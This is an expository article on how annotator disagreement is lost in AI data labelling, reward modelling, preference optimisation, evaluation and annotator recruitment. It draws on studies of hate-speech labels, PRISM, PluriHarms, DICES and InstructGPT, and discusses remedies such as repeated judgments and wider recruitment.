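# Perspectival homogenisation in AI evaluation and alignment data: causes and remedies

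## What perspectival homogenisation is and where it can occur

Perspectival homogenisation is the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement when a team builds or tests an AI system. The philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher introduced the term in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025). Developers of systems that classify posts or answer questions rely on people to label examples, compare a model's answers, and sometimes help write the rules it should follow. These people often disagree, but developers usually want a single label, score or rule, and a relevant view may be lost in producing it.

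Hate-speech labelling is a simple example. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected 1,580 online posts and had five annotators (people who label data or judge model outputs) in each of five countries mark every post as hate or not. One post contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most of the Australian, British and South African annotators marked it as hate, while most of the Americans and Singaporeans did not. Suppose a company recruits four Americans who do not know the word and one Australian who does. The annotators vote four to one, the company labels the post "not hate", and a filter trained on that label learns to treat the slur as harmless.

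The company in this example is invented, but its method is common. Hate-speech projects routinely reduce disagreement to a majority label before training, as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) observed in *When the Majority is Wrong* and Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) still found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. An outsider also couldn't easily check who the annotators were. Of the seven earlier English datasets that Lee and colleagues list, only one has a known country for its annotators. Hiring more Australians would help only partly, because Aboriginal Australians are a small minority in Australia too. More generally, Fleisig and colleagues note that the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the annotators, even though its members are often the best placed to judge the harm.

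### The parts of the definition

According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, perspectival homogenisation occurs when an aspect of an AI system's design, evaluation or alignment unjustifiably excludes or attenuates relevant disagreement. Alignment is the work of making a system behave as people want it to.

An *aspect* can be a whole stage of the work, such as labelling, or a single choice within a stage, such as where to advertise for annotators or how many answer buttons to show.

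*Excluding* a view means keeping it out or deleting it. A team that recruits nobody who knows the slur excludes the hostile reading of the post. So does a team that recruits one such person but stores only the majority's answer. *Attenuating* a view means keeping it but giving it less weight than it deserves. If the company had stored the average of the five votes, the score of 0.2 would have reflected the Australian's judgment, but a filter that removes only posts scoring above 0.5 would still have left the post up.

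Disagreement is *relevant* when it bears on the question the label is supposed to answer, so a slip of the mouse does not count. Defining that question can take some care. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed for their own use, asked annotators from those communities separate questions, including whether the writer was using the slur in a reclaimed way and whether the annotator would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech. Two people can agree that a slur is used in a friendly way and still want different things from a filter, and a dataset with a single "hate" column cannot record both answers. Relevant disagreement also arises outside questions of offence. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, point to the grading of ovarian cancer slides,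 where agreement between raters is low, and warn that majority voting fails when the real experts are a minority.

The last condition is *without justification*. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and people are not wronged just because the decision goes against them. Teams also have good reason to discard answers from bots and from people who did not read the post. This condition makes the concept normative, so no agreement statistic can detect perspectival homogenisation by itself. Five annotators may agree because the post is clear-cut, or because the company picked five people who were bound to agree. The condition also means that two people can accept the definition and still argue over almost every case until they settle which disagreements are worth keeping.

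### From prompts to a finished assistant

Training a chat assistant takes more steps than training a filter that sorts posts into two categories, and most of those steps are built around reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it replies to a request instead of continuing the text. They next collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

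The first step is to collect prompts, the requests the model must respond to. In one prompt, a moderator might ask the assistant whether to take down the same post. If the developers draw their prompts only from American sites, the Australian slur never comes up and nobody has the chance to disagree about it.

For each prompt, the model generates candidate responses, and an annotator picks the better one or rates them. If both candidates treat the post as a harmless grumble, an annotator who reads it as hateful can only choose the better-written version of a view she rejects, and the record of her choice will look like support for that view.

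Who the annotators are depends on recruitment, entry tests and later quality checks. A check that compares each person with the average will flag both careless workers and well-informed dissenters. The answer form matters too, because a form with two buttons and no room for reasons records "this is not hateful" and "I have never seen this word" as the same answer.

Once developers have several judgments about one item, they must decide what to store. Aggregation is any rule that turns several people's judgments into one label, score or decision. A majority vote keeps the most common answer and drops the rest. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, but not who they were or why they gave it.

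The reward model compresses the judgments further. In its standard form it gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two numbers fixes the probability that an annotator will prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers fit $r$ to make the choices in their data as probable as possible. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the annotator, so an Australian and an American who rank the same two answers in opposite orders must share one $r$.

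Preference optimisation comes next: training the language model to produce preferred responses. In RLHF the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, discourages the model from moving far from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reached its goal exactly, the new model would be

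$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This step multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then uses $Z(x)$ to rescale the results so that they add up to one. When $\beta$ is small, the reward outweighs the starting probability. A response that only a minority favours can therefore become rarer, even if the starting model produced it often.

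Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter route. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. One solves the equation above for $r$ and puts the result into the preference formula. Since only the difference between two rewards matters there, $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves nothing but the language model $\pi_\theta$ and its starting version:

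$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The method also removes the separate reward model, but it keeps the single ranking, and its formula also has no term for the annotator.

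RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics in which a program can check the answer. Annotators' preferences have little bearing on whether a sum is right, but they matter for tone, helpfulness and contested judgments like the one about the slur.

Many tests used to evaluate the finished assistant accept only one answer per item, often the majority's, so an assistant that sided with the lone Australian would lose a mark. In other tests, human raters or an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human rater) compare two systems, and the testers report the share of comparisons each system won. A system that mildly pleases most raters and appals a few can win more comparisons than its rival.

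Some developers also consult the public on the rules an assistant should follow. This step falls slightly outside the sequence, because the rules can shape both the instructions to annotators and the training itself. Views can be lost in choosing whom to invite and what to ask, and again when someone condenses several hundred statements into a page of rules.

### Neighbouring ideas

Researchers already had several names for worrying kinds of sameness in AI. The best known is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that this can lead to worse decisions even when no unexpected shock occurs. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the idea to cover similar systems, and defined a harm that might follow from it: outcome homogenisation,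 in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. Their example is a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. They measure it as a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' separate failure rates}}$$

If two employers each independently reject half of all applicants, a quarter of the applicants are rejected by both and $H$ is 1. If the employers run identical software, they both reject the same half and $H$ is 2. With only one decision-maker, the numerator and denominator are equal, so $H$ is always 1, however badly that decision-maker treated the people who supplied its labels.

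Perspectival homogenisation, by contrast, can occur within a single system. Fazelpour and Fleisher illustrate the difference with several content filters, each narrow in a different way. For instance, one platform's filter might miss slurs against Aboriginal Australians, another's might miss slurs against Travellers, and a third's might delete the reclaimed speech of gay users. There is no monoculture, because the filters differ, and no outcome homogenisation, because nobody fares badly on every platform. Yet the team behind each filter may have discarded disagreement that it should have kept.

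The reverse can also happen. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that one shared algorithm could be an ensemble of many different algorithms, and could then do at least as well as the variety it replaced, though they doubt whether this is practical. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed, partly because a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one, whether or not the employers share software. That argument applies poorly to content filters, which have no fixed number of posts to remove. Even if it held everywhere, it would not address perspectival homogenisation, which does not depend on systems being alike.

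The two problems can still make each other worse. In experiments on three fairness datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems that shared training data tended to fail the same people. If a popular dataset has lost its dissenting labels, every model trained on it could also miss those dissenting views.

Low variety in what models write is a separate matter. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) lists several names for it, including "generative monoculture" and "artificial hivemind". The second term comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with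 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the rest were spread across many other images and did not form a second cluster. The paper also found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the similarity threshold used in the earlier work, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is probably real.

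Whoever is right about the rivers, no one's considered view of time was lost. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) makes a useful distinction between how people express themselves and their beliefs, values and ways of interpreting things. An assistant could say in a thousand different ways that the Australian post is harmless, but every version would rest on the same four votes.

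### Why the fault lies in the procedure

Fazelpour and Fleisher treat perspectival homogenisation as a procedural risk, one that concerns how a team reached its result as well as what the result was. Their reasons are partly practical, since a procedural diagnosis locates the cause of a problem. If Australian users complain that an assistant does not treat racist posts as serious, the cause could be the prompts, the pool of annotators, the vote or the reward model. Each needs a different repair, and developers cannot tell from the complaint alone which one to make.

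A team that labels data can also carry out a duty that covers only its own step, because it decides whom it recruits and what it stores. No single team can be responsible for whether an applicant meets the same rejection everywhere, since that depends on what every employer does.

Their remaining reason is that sound procedure is valuable in itself. On this view, people a system will affect are entitled to a fair hearing for their views, even if it would not have changed the decision.

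How the annotators voted matters even to someone who cares only about whether the filter removes the right posts. Fazelpour and Fleisher's points about cause and control still apply, because anyone who wants better outcomes has to know which step to change and who can change it. Their point about a fair hearing will not persuade a strict consequentialist, who denies that a fair hearing has any worth apart from its effects, and nothing in the pipeline can settle that dispute. Someone who judges the filter by its outcomes also needs a way to tell which posts are the right ones to remove. If the company tests its filter against labels from the same five annotators, the filter's handling of the post with the slur will count as a success.

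## Which disagreements are worth keeping

A four-to-one vote does not record why the fifth annotator dissented. In the slur example, she knew a word the others did not. She might instead have pressed the wrong button, taken the post for a quotation, or held stricter views about what a platform should allow. The company would have better reason to keep her vote in some of these cases than in others.

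### Why annotators differ

Carelessness is the easiest cause to understand. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies. A chatbot repeated a user's question word for word instead of answering it. One annotator gave this reply 47 points on one occasion, probably without reading it, and 1 point on another.

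Attentive people can also give unstable answers, and the instability is not always random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. Months later, the same reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones but started one step apart.

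Some items are ambiguous. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image-labelling project whose annotators disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Both readings are sensible, and a clearer instruction would probably end the dispute.

Rewording the instructions won't resolve disagreements that come from differences in expertise. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues see nothing wrong because they don't have that knowledge.

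Finally, people can know the same facts and want different things. In one PRISM conversation, a chatbot agreed with a user that anyone who leads an insurrection cannot be a good person. Two annotators could both understand this reply correctly and still disagree about it, because one might welcome the frank answer while the other might think an assistant should stay out of politics.

Real cases often mix these causes. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. An apparent difference in perception may therefore be a disagreement over the consequences of the label.

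The word "bias" adds to the confusion. If a team treats the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, even if she is not prejudiced. When she belongs to the affected community and knows more than the other annotators, the average may reflect their prejudice.

### Four ways in which dissent can improve knowledge

Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on four lines of research to explain how disagreement helps people get things right. Each benefit depends on conditions, and an ordinary labelling job does not meet all of them.

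People with different backgrounds bring different facts and problem-solving strategies to a group, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. This matters most when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge of a particular setting. Social background may make little difference on a routine task. Diversity can also change how a group talks. Members of a socially uniform group tend to assume that everyone knows what they know, and they feel more pressure to conform, whereas members of a mixed group expect differences and prepare for them. A group gains from this only if its members communicate and feel free to object.

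Standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, supports a stronger claim about whose dissent matters. It holds that what people can know depends partly on their social situation. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a group's oppression and resisting it. People who have developed one often know more about that oppression than others do. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman who recognises "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype where others hear a compliment. This advantage covers only certain subjects, and people don't gain it just by belonging to the group.

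That last condition answers the common criticism that the theory treats all members of a group as alike, since outsiders can achieve a standpoint and some members never do. But a team must then work out who has achieved one. If it looks for people who give insightful labels, it must already know which labels are insightful. If it selects people by group membership, it is relying on demographics again. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations, which makes a team more likely to find the right people but leaves the choice to those leaders and organisations.

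Feminist empiricism, a rival to standpoint theory, explains much of the same advantage by differences in evidence alone. For example, someone who has often been the target of a slur has seen more of how people use it. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory but accept that this weaker view would support a similar argument. The weaker view is probably enough for a labelling team, and it is easier to apply because the team can ask annotators whether they know the word.

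The evidence on demographics also suggests caution about quotas, because it shows that a team can fill every demographic quota and still miss the people who would have disagreed. In the research that Fleisig and colleagues review, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modelled alone, did not predict disagreement well on a hate-speech task. In another study, race did help predict disagreement, as did people's use of social media and their opinions about whether toxic content is a problem. These findings do not test standpoint theory, because a demographic questionnaire does not measure collective reflection.

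Disagreement is also useful when it leads people to argue. When one person denies another's claim, each expects the other to give reasons, so both look for evidence, and each examines the other's case more carefully than their own. Groups that disagree do better on logical puzzles such as the Wason selection task, in which players decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. This benefit requires people to hold opposing views and be able to answer each other. Annotators who vote alone miss it, but a team can restore some of it through discussion or written reasons.

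Disagreement is also evidence about one's own reliability, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. Suppose an engineer trusts a hate-speech filter and then learns that the annotators split over posts of a certain type. She should now trust the filter less on posts of that type, even though she has learned nothing new about any single post. How much less depends on whether the dissenters were well placed to judge. She can make this adjustment only if someone recorded the split. Agreement needs similar scrutiny, because five annotators who all relied on the same American dictionary give little more support than one.

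All four arguments concern knowledge. They explain why a team should keep the evaluator's warning about privacy but give much less help with the chatbot's remark about insurrection, because neither annotator need be better informed. Fazelpour and Fleisher acknowledge moral and political reasons for valuing disagreement but mostly set them aside. The case for keeping conflicts of values has to rest mainly on those reasons, chiefly people's claim to a fair hearing.

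### Disagreement over matters of fact

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can matter even in tasks with a right answer, where developers often assume that any dissent is error. Clinical labelling is one of their main examples. They cite, among others, a 2015 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues of how much pathologists agreed when interpreting breast biopsies.

Suppose one of five pathologists sees cancer in a slide. The patient either has cancer or does not, but the disagreement is still worth keeping. The dissenter may have noticed something the others missed, or she may use a lower threshold for calling cells abnormal. The slide may also contain too little information for anyone to be sure. In each case, a second look or a further test would be worthwhile, and a majority label would hide the need for it.

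Whether annotator disagreement is worth keeping depends on the type of content being labelled. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish three types. "Manifest" content is visible on the surface, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, and they treat disagreement about it as error to be removed. "Latent pattern" content allows clear guidelines but still leaves some reasonable disagreement, as with an unclear photograph. "Latent projective" content, such as sexist language, requires annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping disagreement for the last two types because, they argue, such tasks have no single true label.

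Biopsies fit this scheme badly because they can be hard to interpret, like the unclear photograph, yet there is a true answer. Whether a fact exists is a separate question from whether people can easily see it, and Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument depends on how easily people can see it. They are right that diversity helps with hard factual tasks, and they concede that it adds little to routine ones.

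Fleisig and colleagues report that models fitted to individual annotators did better at factual tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This shows that annotators have stable habits, but not that the dissenters were correct. In a factual task, then, a team should treat a split as unresolved and settle it when better evidence arrives. Such evidence may never arrive for the remark about insurrection.

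### The repeat-judgment test

Asking people the same question twice helps to separate settled differences from chance. Suppose annotators answer yes or no about a set of posts, and they repeat their own answers 85% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time. If everyone had the same probability of saying yes to a given post, and answers varied only by chance, two people would agree as often as one person repeats an answer, which is 85% of the time. Random error alone therefore cannot explain the 25-point gap.

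The reasoning can be made exact. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ says yes to a particular post, and let $\bar p$ be its average over a large pool of people. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\big]}_{\text{agreement with oneself}}-\underbrace{\big[\bar p^{\,2}+(1-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{agreement between people}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other is twice the variance between people, averaged over the posts. In a simple model, each person has a settled answer for each post, and everyone misreports theirs equally often. If people agree with themselves 85% of the time, they misreport their answers about 8% of the time. If they also agree with each other 60% of the time, about 36% of pairs hold opposite settled answers.

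Some annotators being more careless than others cannot explain the gap either. If 30% of annotators tossed a coin every time and the rest always gave the correct answer, self-agreement would again be 85%, but two randomly chosen annotators would still agree 74.5% of the time.

The test assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. People who remember and copy their earlier answers look steadier than they are. To produce the whole gap in this example, they would have to copy about 62% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats, preferably in a different session, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each annotator. That many repeats is adequate for judging a large pool but gives only a rough estimate for one person. With 20 repeats, the estimate for an annotator whose true rate is 85% has a standard error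 of about 8 points.

Even a sound result does not show why two people differ. They may differ reliably because of their values, their expertise or a consistent misreading of the instructions.

Real self-agreement can also be well below 85%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to queries they had made in the past. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, with and without access to personal memories. Ten of the people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, if self-agreement in the earlier example were 68%, 60% agreement between people would be only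 8 points lower.

Few projects measure both how well annotators agree with each other and how well they agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that projects should, and their systematic review found that language-processing research rarely reports self-agreement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a recent exception. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Depending on the kind of similarity, two people's ratings were within one point of each other in 78 to 84% of comparisons, and when people repeated a rating, it changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. These figures use different units, so one cannot simply subtract them.

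In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used estimates of annotators' self-consistency to separate their stable opinions from noise, then scored predictions against each person's stable opinion. Measured this way, performance at detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement remained after they removed the noise, and the usual score had not reflected it.

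### When there is no preference to keep

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that researchers should check whether the answers express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, a phenomenon known as non-attitudes. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

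Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in two alignment datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In each dataset, they found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM count is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and a person can consistently give different scores to different replies.

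A stricter test used only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical. Of these, 25 were classed by hand as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive.

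These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. All 44 entered the sample because their scores differed, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate for PRISM as a whole. The sorting also depended on the coders' view of what people could plausibly care about. They thought nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, and they classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes.

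The evidence on wording is more direct. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one phrasing of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's majority verdicts. The half of the PluriHarms annotators with lower "inconsistency ratios" rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out those with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed 11.

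The ratio compares the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that person's scores. It does not use repeated questions, and prompts within one theme can differ greatly in severity, so an annotator who distinguishes among them can look less consistent than one who condemns them all. The 13-point gap may partly reflect a difference between strict annotators and those who weigh severity.

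A pluralist, who wants AI systems to reflect a range of legitimate views, can accept that the scores for "Hello" are worthless, because removing them excludes no one's views. The Kanye scores are different, because someone torn between two reasonable considerations still holds both. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They want to distinguish such people from those who have no preference or who respond only to surface wording.

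The pluralist can add that random answering would not produce the split between countries in the slur example. *NUTMEG* (2025) builds on this point with a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to look for systematic disagreement instead of treating all dissent as error. The missing-preference objection also applies to majorities. Four people with no opinion can outvote one who has thought about the question, so a team that tests only its dissenters for consistency will make the problem worse. A filter based on the inconsistency ratio would also remove the more permissive half of the pool, which could itself be perspectival homogenisation.

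The objection is therefore a good reason to repeat items, offer an "unsure" button and stop collecting fine-grained scores for greetings, but only a weak reason to discard disagreement that nobody has tested.

### When narrowing is justified

Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position merits preservation, and strong evidence against a position is the clearest reason to set it aside. If a further test settles the biopsy, the label should give the diagnosis, although recording the original split would still help users see that such slides are hard. When experts have reached a justified consensus, Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that an assistant present views in proportion to their support, because equal space would exaggerate the support for outliers. The consensus needs a basis in evidence, since four annotators might agree that a post is harmless only because none of them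 recognises the slur in it.

A legitimate safety rule can justify narrowing the range of views a model reflects, even where opinions differ. A developer may decide that its assistant will never help anyone disable a reactor's safety systems, and apply that rule even to the annotator who rated one such request 0 for harm. The people at risk are not in the conversation, and the rule would not protect them if the developer made an exception whenever an annotator saw no harm. But the developer should be able to say what harm the rule prevents and should apply it only where that harm is plausible. A ban on sabotage instructions does not justify deleting disagreement about a student's question on how reactors work. The developer can also train the assistant to refuse every sabotage request and keep the varied harm ratings, which help show where annotators dispute the boundary.

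Fleisig and colleagues point to control items as a way to remove careless work without removing informed dissent. These items are so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them, so an annotator who fails several has probably not been paying attention.

A team that aims for high agreement can narrow its focus too far. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

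## Who is recruited, screened and kept as an annotator

In the slur example, one of the company's five annotators knew the word. Ordinary hiring could have left the company with no one who did. The vote would then have been five to nil, and the label would have looked more reliable even though none of the annotators knew what the word meant.

### Platform, country and language

Many teams find annotators through an online labour platform, so people who don't use it have no chance to dissent. Fleisig and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small paid tasks, were disproportionately white and young. Equipment also narrows the pool, because many annotation tools work properly only on a desktop computer. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Consensus Trap* that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have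 only a smartphone. A few fast workers can also dominate a dataset, because projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label.

Recruiters also screen annotators by country and language. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), people who give feedback on chatbots are supposed to have a good education and excellent English. This is sensible because they need to understand a reply to judge it. But a filter that admits only American residents would remove almost everyone likely to know an Australian slur.

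Language differences can also look like mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. A requester with only an English answer key would probably have attributed these errors to poor work.

### The qualification test

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains how OpenAI chose its annotators. OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) puts their number at about 40.

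Candidates first flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, then used judgment to make the final choice.

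A strict 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers can pass a candidate who guesses and reject an expert. A candidate who guesses on half of a set of two-way comparisons and agrees with the researchers on the rest will score 75% on average. A careful candidate who disagrees with them on 30% of the items, because she knows something about those items that they don't, will score 70%. OpenAI's softer procedure made it possible to accept the expert anyway, and the question about cultural groups could have helped, but only if someone looked beyond her score.

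OpenAI used the question about cultural groups as a substitute for demographic hiring, which it said it could not do for legal reasons. In a voluntary survey that 19 of the annotators answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About nine in ten had a university degree, and nobody was 65 or older. The pool was fairly international, but everyone in it had passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers, and recruiting across several countries does not undo that selection.

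InstructGPT is an old case, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI or its competitors choose annotators today. But other projects have also used its method. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes agreement with experts as a measure that teams use to decide which labellers to keep.

### Monitoring after hiring

Annotators can also be removed after they start work. Even DICES, a Google dataset built to record disagreement about the safety of chatbot replies, used disagreement as a warning sign. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that they flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or took a suspiciously short or long time. They read each flagged person's responses before deciding whom to remove, and removed 31 people.

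The manual check is important here because it gives an informed dissenter a chance to stay. It also takes skill. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

Removing raters can also upset a carefully balanced pool. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one part of its data most fully. In that part, 123 people rated every conversation, and the team later dropped 19 of them. The published counts from before and after show that it dropped 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Perhaps those men were less careful. We can't tell from the counts, but outsiders can use them to see the change and ask about it, which is a good reason to publish both sets.

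### Pay and the fear of rejection

Workers who know that someone is checking their answers may change them. Munir and colleagues call it "performative alignment" when workers who fear they won't be paid suppress their own judgment and guess what the requester wants. The Australian annotator might recognise the slur, suspect that the company's staff do not, and mark the post "not hate" to protect her earnings. Nothing later in the process could recover her view, and asking her twice would not help because she would have the same reason to answer falsely again.

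*The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, found that 73% focused on the Global North and 10% on the Global South alone. The papers were selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword filter reduced these to 3,043, reading titles and abstracts left 489, and reading those in full left 346. Three researchers then grouped the findings into themes, from recruitment to aggregation.

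The review also reports that workers spend about a third of their time, unpaid, searching for tasks and dealing with the platform, and that payment per item rewards quick, generic labels. It recommends paying workers for their time and giving them the right to refuse a project without damaging their ratings.

A thematic reading can show that penalties distort answers and explain how, but it can't show how often. The review cites three papers for its central claim about non-payment, one of them about low-income women doing crowd work. Only 29 of the 346 papers deal mainly with alignment or RLHF, so the finding may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers for a laboratory. The search terms included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", which probably brought in papers already critical of the industry. The reviewers acknowledge that they left out journals, workshops and regional conferences.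 Some of the citations also need checking, since one of three papers cited for the accuracy of volunteers is about model uncertainty and algorithmic discrimination.

Conditions also vary between projects. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair. They had all passed the screening and chosen to reply, so they are not the people most likely to complain. Homan and colleagues say the DICES raters were contractors whose wages complied with local living-wage laws, but do not give the rate.

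### Two attempts to widen the pool

DICES contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. For 990 of them, the team gathered 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from raters in India and the United States. Raters in the United States judged the other 350, and the team aimed for equal numbers of these raters in twelve groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After the team removed some raters, 104 remained who had rated all 350 conversations. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation.

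One exchange shows why the extra raters were useful. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, most members of a five-person panel would call it unsafe about 84% of the time if all five were Black, and about 25% of the time if all five were White. In a project of ordinary size, recruitment alone could therefore determine the label without anyone noticing the disagreement.

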